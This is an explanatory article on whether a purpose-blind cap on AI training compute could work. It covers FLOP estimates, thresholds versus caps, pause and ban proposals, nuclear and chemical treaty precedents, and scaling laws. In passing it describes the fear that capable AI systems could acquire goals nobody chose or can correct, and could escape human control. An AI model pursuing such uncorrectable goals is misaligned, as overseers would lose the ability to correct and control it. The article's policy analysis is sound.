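# Can a ban on large AI training runs work without distinguishing beneficial from harmful development?

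## What would a ban on large training runs prohibit?

A ban on large training runs would forbid anyone to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Researchers and campaigners have proposed versions since 2023, mostly because they fear that AI systems far more capable than people could escape human control. The usual version is purpose-blind: it applies to every run above a given size, whoever does it and whatever the model is for. A group of hospitals building a medical model would face the same limit as a company building a tool for cyberattacks. Supporters consider this the rule's main merit, because governments cannot reliably tell in advance which projects will turn out well. Critics consider it the main defect, arguing that the limit would stop useful work, allow some dangerous work, and hold general-purpose AI at whatever level it had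 reached when the law took effect.

### Training runs and how to measure them

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. In a training run, a program feeds the model one example after another, measures the error in each output, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips running for months.

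Developers train large language models, the kind behind chatbots, in two stages. In pre-training, the model gains most of its general knowledge by learning to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Post-training then refines the model or adds skills, for instance through further practice on particular tasks or through rewards for answers that people rate highly. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference, which a ban on training would normally still allow. A single answer takes far less computation than a training run, but according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the total for a heavily used model can eventually exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude.

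Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run. Each operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. This total is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, or operations per second, which measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips.

For language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

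A token is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 is roughly the number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error takes about four more.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, at roughly six FLOP per parameter per token (6 × 7 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13). Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, but chips spend much of a training run waiting for data or for one another. If they average 40% of their peak, 2,000 H100s would need about three months.

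The formula is rough but fairly accurate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, checked it against a detailed count for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the detailed count 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6%. It also fits an example in the Commission's guidelines, reported by PPC Land, of a model with 3.8 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens and 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. For designs that use only part of the model for each token, only the active parameters count. A regulator who cannot see a model's design can instead multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed they achieved. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. That is close enough for limits that differ by powers of ten,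 but the choice of method could determine whether a run planned just under a limit is allowed.

A developer can work out either figure in advance, so it would know whether its plan was legal before training starts.

There is less agreement about which computation to include in the total. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run. The European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the computation used to generate artificial training data. When a small model learns from a larger one's output, *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a proposal by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, would also count the training of the larger model. The same model can therefore be below one country's limit and above another's, even if the two limits are the same number. Erben and colleagues advise regulators to count safety training, because it is often hard to tell techniques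 that make a model safer from techniques that make it more capable, and some do both. The case for ignoring purpose altogether rests on a similar difficulty in telling whole projects that are beneficial from those that are harmful.

### Reporting thresholds, caps and capability bans

Several quite different rules go by the name of "AI limits" in public debate, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

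A reporting threshold requires developers to tell the authorities about models above it and perhaps to test them. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP could pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, but may still train and sell it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first threshold of this sort, and President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends such thresholds as an easy way to filter for the models that deserve a closer look.

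A compute cap makes any training run above a set amount of compute illegal. Aguirre's scheme requires registration for runs above 10^25 FLOP and prohibits those above 10^27. Other schemes also require a licence for runs within a certain range, and unlike a cap, licensing requires an official to look at the individual project. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, covers eight proposals. Four of them set a cap, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

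A reporting threshold and a cap can be set at the same amount of compute, but catching a harmless model has very different consequences under each. The threshold would require the developer to run some tests and fill in forms, while the cap would prevent the model from being trained. Compute could therefore be a good guide to which developers a regulator should inspect but too crude a guide to what a government should forbid.

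A capability ban forbids a kind of system, most often superintelligence, regardless of how much computation went into making it. Someone has to define such a system and recognise it, preferably before it exists. Proposed definitions differ. The Future of Life Institute, a US-based nonprofit, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, two members of the US Congress, uses a broader definition that includes systems matching human performance across a broad range of tasks.

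These rules would treat the 70-billion-parameter model from the example very differently. At 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, it falls below the EU's threshold, so its provider would not have to notify the Commission on grounds of compute. Training it would be an offence under the 10^24 cap that Scher and colleagues propose, because it uses about six times that much compute. A ban on superintelligence would not cover it, because a model of that size built with 2024 methods falls far short of every definition above.

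In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill that would impose a moratorium on building data centres (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Unlike a ban on training runs, this would slow the growth of computing capacity but let companies go on training in the data centres they already have.

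### From a six-month pause to a worldwide ban

Proposals also differ in how long a ban would last and whom it would bind. By the end of March 2023, campaigners had taken positions near both ends of that range.

The idea reached a wide public on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most capable public model, about a week earlier. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree. They wanted to use the time to develop shared safety rules, and said they were not seeking a pause on AI development in general.

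The letter gave no compute figure, so "more powerful" could mean either a bigger run or a more able model. The signatories asked for a verifiable pause, but Fortune (2023) noted that they did not explain how anyone would verify it. They also wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once there was confidence that the effects would be positive. The pause would have applied to every laboratory alike, but this standard for development after the pause requires judging whether AI is beneficial or harmful, which a purpose-blind rule is meant to avoid. The leading laboratories kept training throughout the six months.

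Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, refused to sign. In an essay for *Time* the same month, he wrote that the letter asked for too little to solve the problem. He thought that making superhuman AI safe might take thirty years or more, and that humanity would not survive a failed first attempt. So he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium, with a ceiling on the computing power that anyone could use to train a system. Governments would lower the ceiling as training methods grew more efficient. They would also shut down the large chip clusters, track every AI chip sold and, as a last resort, be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

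Yudkowsky's proposed ban made no exception for governments or militaries. He considered one for models trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet, but said he would drop it at once if it complicated the rule. This is a clear statement of the purpose-blind position, because he recognized that some large runs might be worthwhile and was willing to give them up to keep the rule simple.

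In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second, much shorter text, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The text set no compute limit and no end date. Its signatories have described it in different ways. One, writing in Asia Times, called it a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a later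 reprint of the institute's press release).

A ban that ends when certain conditions are met can fairly be called temporary or permanent, because it is formally temporary but permanent in effect if nobody can meet the conditions. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe their plan in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* as a temporary halt to training above a threshold. Scher and colleagues expect that theirs could last for decades. The conditions for resuming training are a better basis for comparing such proposals than the word "pause".

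A ban's geographic reach matters as much as its duration. A national ban binds the companies that one government can reach, which may include companies abroad. Aguirre's version starts as an American measure, but it would cover any firm that does business in the United States or uses chips made there. A global ban needs a treaty and some way to deal with states that stay out. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They thought the next contender would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up if the United States and China stopped together without enforcing the halt elsewhere. These are rough guesses, but they explain why people who want a long halt nearly always want a worldwide one.

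As of December 2026, no such ban is law. The Sanders-Casar bill, introduced in September, faced long odds in Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive it in January, when the new Congress meets. Several other bills and drafts are circulating, but the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on what a final law should contain. The leading ideas it lists, such as federal safety standards, independent evaluation and mandatory incident reports, belong with the reporting thresholds rather than the caps. The heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September. One of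 them, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, wants to slow development without stopping it. Outside government, a new group called Irreplaceable has begun a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. There are also draft treaties, though Scher and colleagues concede that theirs lacks the necessary political will.

### What it would mean for a ban to work

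A government or group of governments that bans very large training runs must at least believe that, as a class, they are dangerous enough to stop. A purpose-blind cap, which forbids every run above a fixed size, only removes the need for an official to decide what each project's model is for and whether it will do more good than harm. Can a ban work without that decision?

The answer depends on what "work" means. It can mean that the ban prevents anyone from building dangerous models, including by routes the limit does not cover. It can mean that governments can enforce the ban and catch violators without first finding out what a model was for. Or it can mean that the ban does more good than harm, counting the loss of the medicines, discoveries and income that larger models would have brought. A ban could succeed in one of these senses and fail in another. With inspectors in every large data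 centre, governments might fully enforce a cap and still miss a dangerous model trained with a tenth of the compute the cap allows. A cap low enough to rule that model out would stop many more harmless ones.

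## Why have a rule that ignores what a model is for?

A government that caps training compute could still let some very large runs through, such as one for a cancer research model, or one by a laboratory with a good safety record. Supporters of a purpose-blind cap think it should not. Their case has five premises:

1. Nobody can reliably predict, before training, what a general-purpose model will be able to do.
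2. The same general-purpose model can serve good and bad ends, so a developer's stated purpose settles little.
3. An exception for beneficial work would reward developers for relabelling their projects and lobbying for permission.
4. Rival governments can agree on a number more easily than on one another's intentions.
5. If the worst outcome is irreversible, stopping some harmless runs is the cheaper mistake.

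Premises 1 to 4 are reasons to doubt that officials can sort good projects from bad ones. Someone who accepted all four could still conclude that governments should allow every run, since they cannot tell which ones to stop. The case for a ban also needs the claim about irreversible harm.

### Predicting a model before it exists

In two proposals, a compute limit that ignores a model's purpose is a second-best option, to be used until a better one is workable. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty sets the strictest cap by forbidding training runs above 10^24 FLOP, write that they would prefer to limit training by what the resulting system can do. Since nobody can confidently predict that beforehand, they settle for compute as "an available proxy". In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would ideally have an international body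 approve projects based on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. They thought the science of AI safety was too undeveloped for that, so they used a limit on pre-training compute instead.

Scher and colleagues argue that governments would act too late if they waited to test a finished model and forbade it only if it turned out to be dangerous. A trained model is a file that people can copy or steal, so governments would then have to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another. They expect controls on running models to be more invasive than controls on training them.

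The premise that it is hard to predict what a model will do is much weaker for narrow models. A team training a weather model knows fairly well what it will do. Unpredictability is therefore a reason to ignore differences of purpose among general-purpose models, but not to treat a weather model like a chatbot.

The argument from unpredictability is also hard to reconcile with any particular cap, because choosing one requires some knowledge of what a given amount of compute produces. Scher and colleagues rely on experience. Models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared innocuous, and they expect models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP to be safe with 2025 methods. But by their own count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2025, so ignorance about untried sizes cannot explain a cap below the compute used for all of those models.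 The cap is that low to leave a safety margin, because better methods will make a 10^24 FLOP model more capable. That may be sensible, but it is a judgement about how much risk to accept and does not follow from unpredictability.

Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a critique of the 2023 pause letter, argues that large AI systems will also have benefits nobody can foresee. An official who cannot predict whether a model will help design a weapon cannot predict whether it will help design a medicine either.

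### Why a stated purpose settles little

A model that can explain to a student how a virus enters a cell has some of the knowledge needed to make a virus more dangerous, even if the company that trained it meant only to help students. A model's purpose can also change after training. The company can sell it, a government can requisition it, and a few weeks of post-training can adapt it to a different task.

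How much a model's purpose matters depends on which danger one fears. If the fear is misuse, a developer's intentions matter somewhat. A developer who removes dangerous material from the training data and controls who can use the model lowers the risk, while one who is building a cyberweapon raises it. Intentions hardly matter if the fear is loss of control. Scher and colleagues mainly worry that developers will create very capable systems with goals that nobody chose or can correct. On that view, a hospital's model and a weapons laboratory's model would be about equally dangerous if they were equally capable.

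This is a better reason to ignore purpose than the observation that technology has good and bad uses, which is also true of ordinary tools like kitchen knives. But it will persuade only people who share the fear. People who worry mainly about criminals or hostile states have good reason to ask who is training a model and for whom.

Under the draft treaty's definitions, AI development that exceeds the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so a developer could not use its real aim as a defence.

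### Rules, standards and exceptions

Lawyers have long debated a similar choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, because lawmakers settle what it requires before anybody drives. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what it required. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, found that rules usually take more work to write, while standards take more work to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for the court that later judges them. People are also more likely to follow a rule, because they can more easily find out what it requires. The drawback is that a rule fits some cases poorly. A speed limit forbids some safe driving on an empty motorway and permits some dangerous driving on ice.

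A developer can check in advance whether a planned training run would exceed a compute cap. Under a ban on "harmful" training, it would need to know how an official would weigh the run's benefits against its dangers, and it could not work that out. However, a cap will block some harmless models and allow some dangerous ones.

Kaplow's comparison, however, supports a cap less strongly than it first appears to. A rule is worth the effort of writing when many people have to apply it many times, as drivers do. Fewer than a hundred models above 10^24 FLOP existed by mid-2025, so an agency could have afforded to examine every one. Saving money on case-by-case review is therefore a weak reason for a cap. The better reasons are that officials might judge badly, and that judging a project after it has caused a catastrophe is useless. Licensing projects in advance would solve the timing problem but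 would still depend on the officials' judgement.

Kaplow also treats when lawmakers settle a law's content and how detailed the law should be as separate questions. A rule settled in advance could still set one cap for language models and a higher one for models of proteins, or exempt any model trained only on weather records. So the theory supports deciding in advance, but it gives no reason to ignore purpose. To justify ignoring it, supporters need the separate claim that exceptions invite abuse.

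The claim is plausible because developers know far more about their projects than any official does. If calling a model "medical" entitled a company to a hundred times more compute, companies would claim medical uses for the general-purpose models they already wanted to train. An exception is harder to abuse if it is defined by a model's training data rather than its intended use. Inspectors with access to the data could tell whether a model had learned only from protein sequences, but they would have a much harder time deciding whether a language model trained on most of the internet was really "for medical research".

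Companies would still lobby under a numerical cap, pressing for a higher limit or for a definition that left out part of their training. But they would all be arguing over the same figure, and a concession to one company would also benefit its rivals. A system of exceptions lets each company argue privately for its own. Scher and colleagues propose a strict cap but still allow carve-outs for things like self-driving cars and medical technology, which suggests that exceptions are hard to avoid entirely.

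### How negotiators dealt with "peaceful" nuclear explosions

Governments have faced this problem with nuclear tests. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests of nuclear weapons to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. According to the Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a 1976 White House document, both countries had carried out many larger tests in the previous decade. But both also had programmes for using nuclear explosions in civil engineering, such as digging canals or releasing natural gas. A country could have set off a 500-kiloton explosion, called it canal digging, and learned from it what the treaty was meant to stop it learning.

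The two governments spent 18 months negotiating a second treaty to close the gap. In the U.S. Department of State's official text and commentary, *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes*, American officials said they saw no essential difference between the technology of an explosive device used as a weapon and one used for peaceful purposes. They added in the department's *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* that the parties had tried hard to find a way to allow bigger peaceful explosions without giving away military benefits, and had found none. So the 1976 treaty set the same 150-kiloton limit for peaceful explosions as for weapon tests.

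Even when deciding which treaty covered an explosion, the negotiators went by location rather than purpose. Any explosion at a designated weapons test site counted as a weapon test, and any explosion elsewhere counted as peaceful. They did not manage to exclude purpose entirely, because under an agreed statement, developing and testing a nuclear explosive could never count as a "peaceful application".

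They also made an exception based on whether explosions could be measured, regardless of the projects' merit. A group of explosions could total up to 1,500 kilotons if no single one exceeded 150 and the other side could measure each of them. If the total exceeded 150 kilotons, observers from the other country had a right to be on site with their instruments. The Soviet Union had never before agreed to on-site observation on its own territory. Drafters of an AI treaty could similarly give more room to developers who accept closer inspection.

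In 1974, India announced that it had set off an underground nuclear device for peaceful purposes, and in May 1998 it announced that it had carried out five nuclear tests (United Nations, 2000). Whatever Indian planners intended in 1974, other governments could not tell from the word "peaceful" what India would later do with the technology.

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 went further, forbidding "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". This wording follows a 1963 treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*. According to an American analysis in the Federation's *Article VIII*, the US delegation opposed every attempt to exempt peaceful explosions because it saw no way to rule out a military benefit. Canada told the Conference on Disarmament (1996) that it rejected the whole concept of a peaceful nuclear explosion. Not everyone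 agreed, and the treaty lets any party ask a review conference, held every ten years, to consider allowing such explosions, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The parties would then have to amend the treaty in a way that excluded military benefits, which the United States believes is impossible.

On premise 3, the history of test bans favours supporters of a purpose-blind rule. Experienced negotiators had a strong motive to find a workable exception for beneficial explosions, but they tried twice and failed both times.

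### How much a number helps rivals to agree

The same history supports premise 4 less well. Scher and colleagues argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over what words mean, and the 150-kiloton limit did make the definition of "peaceful" matter less. But governments still fought over what the number should be. In the talks that led to the 1996 treaty, the United States and Britain wanted to keep the right to very small "hydronuclear" tests. China feared that it lacked the technology for them, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, and held out for a ban on any weapon test that released nuclear energy. Each government preferred the limit that suited its own laboratories. According to *Unfinished Business*, UNIDIR's history of the negotiations, the United States and France did not commit to a limit of zero until 1995.

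The same would probably be true of AI. A country with more chips than its rivals would favour a high cap, and a country whose engineers were better at getting results from fewer chips would favour a low one.

Even a limit of zero has not prevented accusations. The United States has alleged that China carried out a secret nuclear test, which China denies. According to VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, the seismic signals were too small for the international monitoring network to identify their cause with confidence, which it can do for explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. On-site inspections might settle the dispute, but the test-ban treaty provides for them only once it takes effect. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) still lists the treaty as not in force, thirty years after it opened for signature, and Russia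 has withdrawn its ratification.

This quarrel still differs from one over intentions, because an inspector with enough access could find out whether China set off a nuclear explosion. If the treaty had allowed peaceful explosions, China could have admitted the explosion and called it peaceful, and no instrument could have settled whether it was. Under a numerical limit, rivals still have to bargain and may still accuse each other of cheating, but the accusations concern a fact that inspectors can look for.

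### Treaties that do judge purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, by contrast, does consider purpose. Under Article II, a toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Phosgene, for example, killed many soldiers in the First World War, but chemical companies now use it to make plastics. Banning phosgene for all uses would have shut down a useful industry, so the negotiators made purpose the deciding factor and treated quantity as evidence of it.

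A rule based on purpose can work for chemicals partly because chemists know what a chemical such as phosgene does before they make it. An inspector only has to find out what the owner intends to do with it, and can look for clues in the quantities, equipment and customers. But nobody can say for certain what a general-purpose model will be able to do before it is trained, so an inspector would have to work out both what the model could do and how its owner would use it.

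*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, gives a more general account of when states manage to control a technology with both military and civilian uses. It compares 24 technologies by how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, and by how widely the armed forces and the rest of the economy use the technology. If the two versions look alike, inspectors have to look closely. If the technology is also widely used, close inspection will expose many other secrets, so states will not want to let inspectors in.

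Battleships were easy to recognise by their heavy armour and enormous guns, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 could limit them without inspections. Plants that enrich uranium for power stations look the same as plants that enrich it for bombs, but few other activities depend on them, so states have been willing to admit inspectors. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a complete ban on anti-satellite weapons would be impossible to verify, because satellites and spacecraft built for other missions could also serve as weapons, and that inspections close enough to help would reveal too much. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of weapons that are hard to distinguish and inspections that reveal too much a "dead zone". They place AI in it and expect attempts to control military AI by treaty to fail.

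That seems to make any AI treaty harder to enforce, but a compute cap that ignores a model's purpose avoids part of the problem. The hard part of inspection, in their account, is distinguishing forbidden military uses from permitted civilian ones. Under a cap, inspectors would instead need to know whether a model, military or not, was trained with more compute than the limit. To do that, they would have to tell a large training run from a small one, or from inference. They might still learn about other work in the same data centres, which also serve banks, hospitals and intelligence agencies.

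The alternative Vaynman and Volpe suggest is to regulate what states do with a technology instead of which capabilities they have. They acknowledge that governments could then respond only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for most weapons, but a late response would be useless if, as some people fear, humanity did not survive the first AI failure.

Scher and colleagues also cite the 1922 naval treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have. It is a fair precedent for that, since the United States and others had to scrap dozens of large warships. But it doesn't support ignoring purpose, because its size limits applied to warships and shipping companies could still build liners as large as they pleased. Anyone could tell a warship from a liner, so the negotiators had no reason to treat them alike.

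### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Governments treated nuclear fuel differently from nuclear explosions. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them but may produce nuclear fuel, as long as inspectors can check that they use it peacefully. The purpose of fuel production was no easier to judge than the purpose of an explosion. Vaynman and Volpe note that in 1957 the CIA was already warning that a country with a fairly large civilian programme would need relatively little extra investment to start making weapons. Yet the Soviet Union and the United States accepted a limit on explosions that ignored their purpose and a system for fuel that depended on its use within a decade of each other.

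The most likely explanation is that the civilian uses differed so much in value. The American programme for peaceful explosions, Project Plowshare, ended in 1977 after twenty years without a commercial application, so the country lost almost nothing by giving up the larger explosions. Nuclear power promised electricity, so governments were willing to pay for inspectors and accept some risk of cheating to keep it.

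Large general-purpose models are much more like nuclear power stations than peaceful nuclear explosions. Brookings lists benefits from AI in fields including drug development, medical diagnosis, weather forecasting and education. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement they propose would give up valuable capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. If governments treat AI as they treated nuclear technology, they will want a system that lets the valuable uses continue, which would make the test-ban treaties the wrong precedent.

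Supporters of a cap answer by pointing to how the system for nuclear fuel turned out. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons anyway. North Korea joined, left and built them too. The world has so far survived these failures, but Scher and colleagues argue that it could not risk even one superintelligence built outside their agreement. The disagreement then depends on whether AI is as dangerous as they believe, which nuclear history cannot settle.

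The analogy has another weakness. A kiloton measures the destructive force of the explosion itself, while training compute measures one ingredient of a model. A 150-kiloton explosion is as powerful today as it was in 1976, but 10^24 FLOP produces a more capable model each year as methods improve. Scher and colleagues claim only that past treaties show governments can put such measures into practice, not that the measures will work for AI.

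### Does a number only move the argument?

Critics doubt that a government can avoid difficult judgements by limiting size instead of separating good projects from bad ones. Brookings raised this objection within weeks of the 2023 pause letter. Someone would still have to decide how large is too large, how to measure size and who should measure it, and then write the rules without leaving loopholes.

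Some of this is out of date. The letter gave no figure, but later proposals are specific. Scher and colleagues define a training run, say how to count operations at different levels of numerical precision, have an international technical body review declared runs, and set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models. Other proposals also answer these questions, though differently.

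A number, even an imprecise one, is also easier to apply than a judgement of merit. Engineers estimating the compute of the same run will usually get fairly similar results, whereas two officials deciding whether a planned model will be good for humanity could reach opposite conclusions from the same file, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

But Brookings is right that a cap still requires a judgement about benefit and harm. A government that chooses a cap of 10^24 FLOP over one of 10^27 has decided that the models in between are, taken together, not worth their dangers. Judging a whole class of models is in one way easier than judging each project, because the government can draw on experience with many past models and does not have to guess about a particular one. It is also riskier, because setting the cap too low stops every model in the class instead of the single model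 an official would stop by wrongly refusing a project.

Brookings also asked whether a moratorium would cover research that made it possible to build powerful AI with less training. A numerical cap on training doesn't help answer that question. Scher and colleagues would restrict such research, but someone would then have to decide which research was dangerous, and the cap was meant to avoid that kind of judgement.

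### Which mistake is cheaper?

The claim about irreversible harm is easier to assess with a little algebra. Suppose that officials could examine every proposed run above the cap. Let q be the share of those runs that are dangerous, d the share of dangerous runs that the officials would catch, and f the share of harmless runs that they would stop by mistake. Let L be the loss from one dangerous run and B the benefit of one harmless run. A complete ban is then better than case-by-case review if

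q × (1 − d) × L > (1 − q) × (1 − f) × B

The left side is the expected loss from dangerous runs that get past the officials. The right side is the benefit of harmless runs that the officials would allow but the ban prevents.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one run in a thousand is dangerous, and that officials judging each run catch 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly stop 10% of the harmless ones. Banning every run is then better than relying on their judgment only if a dangerous run does about 9,000 times as much harm as a harmless one does good. That ratio falls to about 1,800 if officials catch only half of the dangerous runs, and rises to about 90,000 if they catch 99%. The case for a ban that ignores purpose therefore weakens as officials get better at judging, which is why Scher and Thiergart could regard compute as a stopgap.

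If the loss is human extinction, many people would say that it exceeds any of these ratios. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction from future AI unacceptable, and point out that nuclear power regulators take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. But a loss that large would also justify banning runs just below the cap, or far below it, unless the chance of disaster there were close to zero. However large L is, supporters of a cap at a particular level need some evidence that the danger above it is appreciably greater than the danger below.

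The inequality also assumes that a ban removes the danger. If developers moved to countries outside the agreement or reached the same capabilities with smaller runs, the ban would prevent less harm, but the lost benefits would be just as large.

Some of the losses from a ban would also be irreversible, such as the deaths of people from a disease that a larger model would have helped to cure. Scher and colleagues accept that their scheme, which centralizes control of chips and tracks researchers, could create some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think a race to superintelligence creates a greater one.

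However, a government that discovers it has set the cap too low can raise it, and many of the benefits it held back will only have been delayed. Nobody can correct a cap that was set too high if the result is extinction. This is a strong reason to err on the side of caution, as long as governments could in fact raise the cap once they had grounds to.

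## Which harmless models would a compute cap stop, and which dangerous ones would it miss?

A compute cap would not perfectly separate dangerous models from harmless ones, because some large models are outdated chatbots or tools for studying genomes, and some small ones might help a person do serious harm. How many models it would misclassify depends on the level of the cap and on how closely danger rises with training compute.

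### From compute to error, and from error to skill

Developers measure a language model's prediction error with a number called the loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. As training compute grows, the loss falls along smooth curves that researchers call scaling laws. A simplified version is

loss ≈ E + A × C^(−b)

C is the training compute. E is the error that would remain however large the run, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller runs. If b were 0.15, each tenfold increase in compute would remove about 29% of the avoidable error, the part above E. A model trained with 10^27 FLOP would then have about 35% of the avoidable error of one trained with 10^24. The curve holds only if developers increase parameters and data in the right proportion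 and can find enough good data.

A model's danger depends on what it can do, and its abilities improve less smoothly with compute than its loss does. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, early versions of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication. Performance then jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

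Part of the explanation may be how people score such tests. Suppose a task takes twenty steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish about 1% of its attempts. At 95% per step it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. Accuracy at each step improved gradually, but counting only finished tasks makes the improvement look like a leap. Some researchers conclude that sudden new abilities are an illusion created by the scoring. The distinction makes little difference to a regulator, because harm often depends on finishing the whole task, as with a cyberattack that does no damage if it fails at the last step.

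Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on a few tasks, though on some of these, performance improved again in models that were larger still. A government that caps training at 10^24 FLOP can therefore predict the loss of a model trained at that limit fairly well, but not which tasks the model will be able to do.

Even so, compute is a good guide to general ability among similar models. When developers don't publish a model's compute, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps the main public database of training runs, sometimes estimates it from the model's scores on standard tests. To check this method, Epoch hid the known compute of several models and estimated it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That error is small when the proposed caps differ by a factor of a thousand, and the estimates could not be this close if test scores and compute were only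 weakly related.

But the check covered only language models that used compute fairly efficiently. Epoch did not try the method on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores may follow a different curve.

The remaining step, from ability to danger, is the least reliable. The harm a capable model does also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with attacks and failures. None of these factors depends on the number of operations in a training run.

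### What the defenders of compute thresholds were defending

Researchers argued over these weaknesses in 2024, when the United States and the European Union had just written compute thresholds into their rules. Heim and Koessler (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI, gave the fullest defence of the thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. They argued that compute was the best available way to pick out models that deserve a regulator's attention. Developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing a model's design or data. It is also harder to game than a particular test, because a company can deliberately do badly on a test, while using less compute with the same methods normally produces a worse model.

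The computer scientist Sara Hooker, the best-known critic of fixed compute thresholds, called them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in a 2024 paper quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). She described the relationship between compute and risk as highly uncertain and rapidly changing. A developer can make a model much more capable after training it, and better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability.

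Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's paper lacked nuance about what thresholds were for. Yet they largely agreed with Hooker that compute is a poor measure of risk, citing the paper and calling compute a "very crude proxy". They disagreed with Hooker about how the law should use compute, which they wanted to serve only as an initial filter. Models above the threshold would face tests and risk assessments, and the results would determine the developer's obligations.

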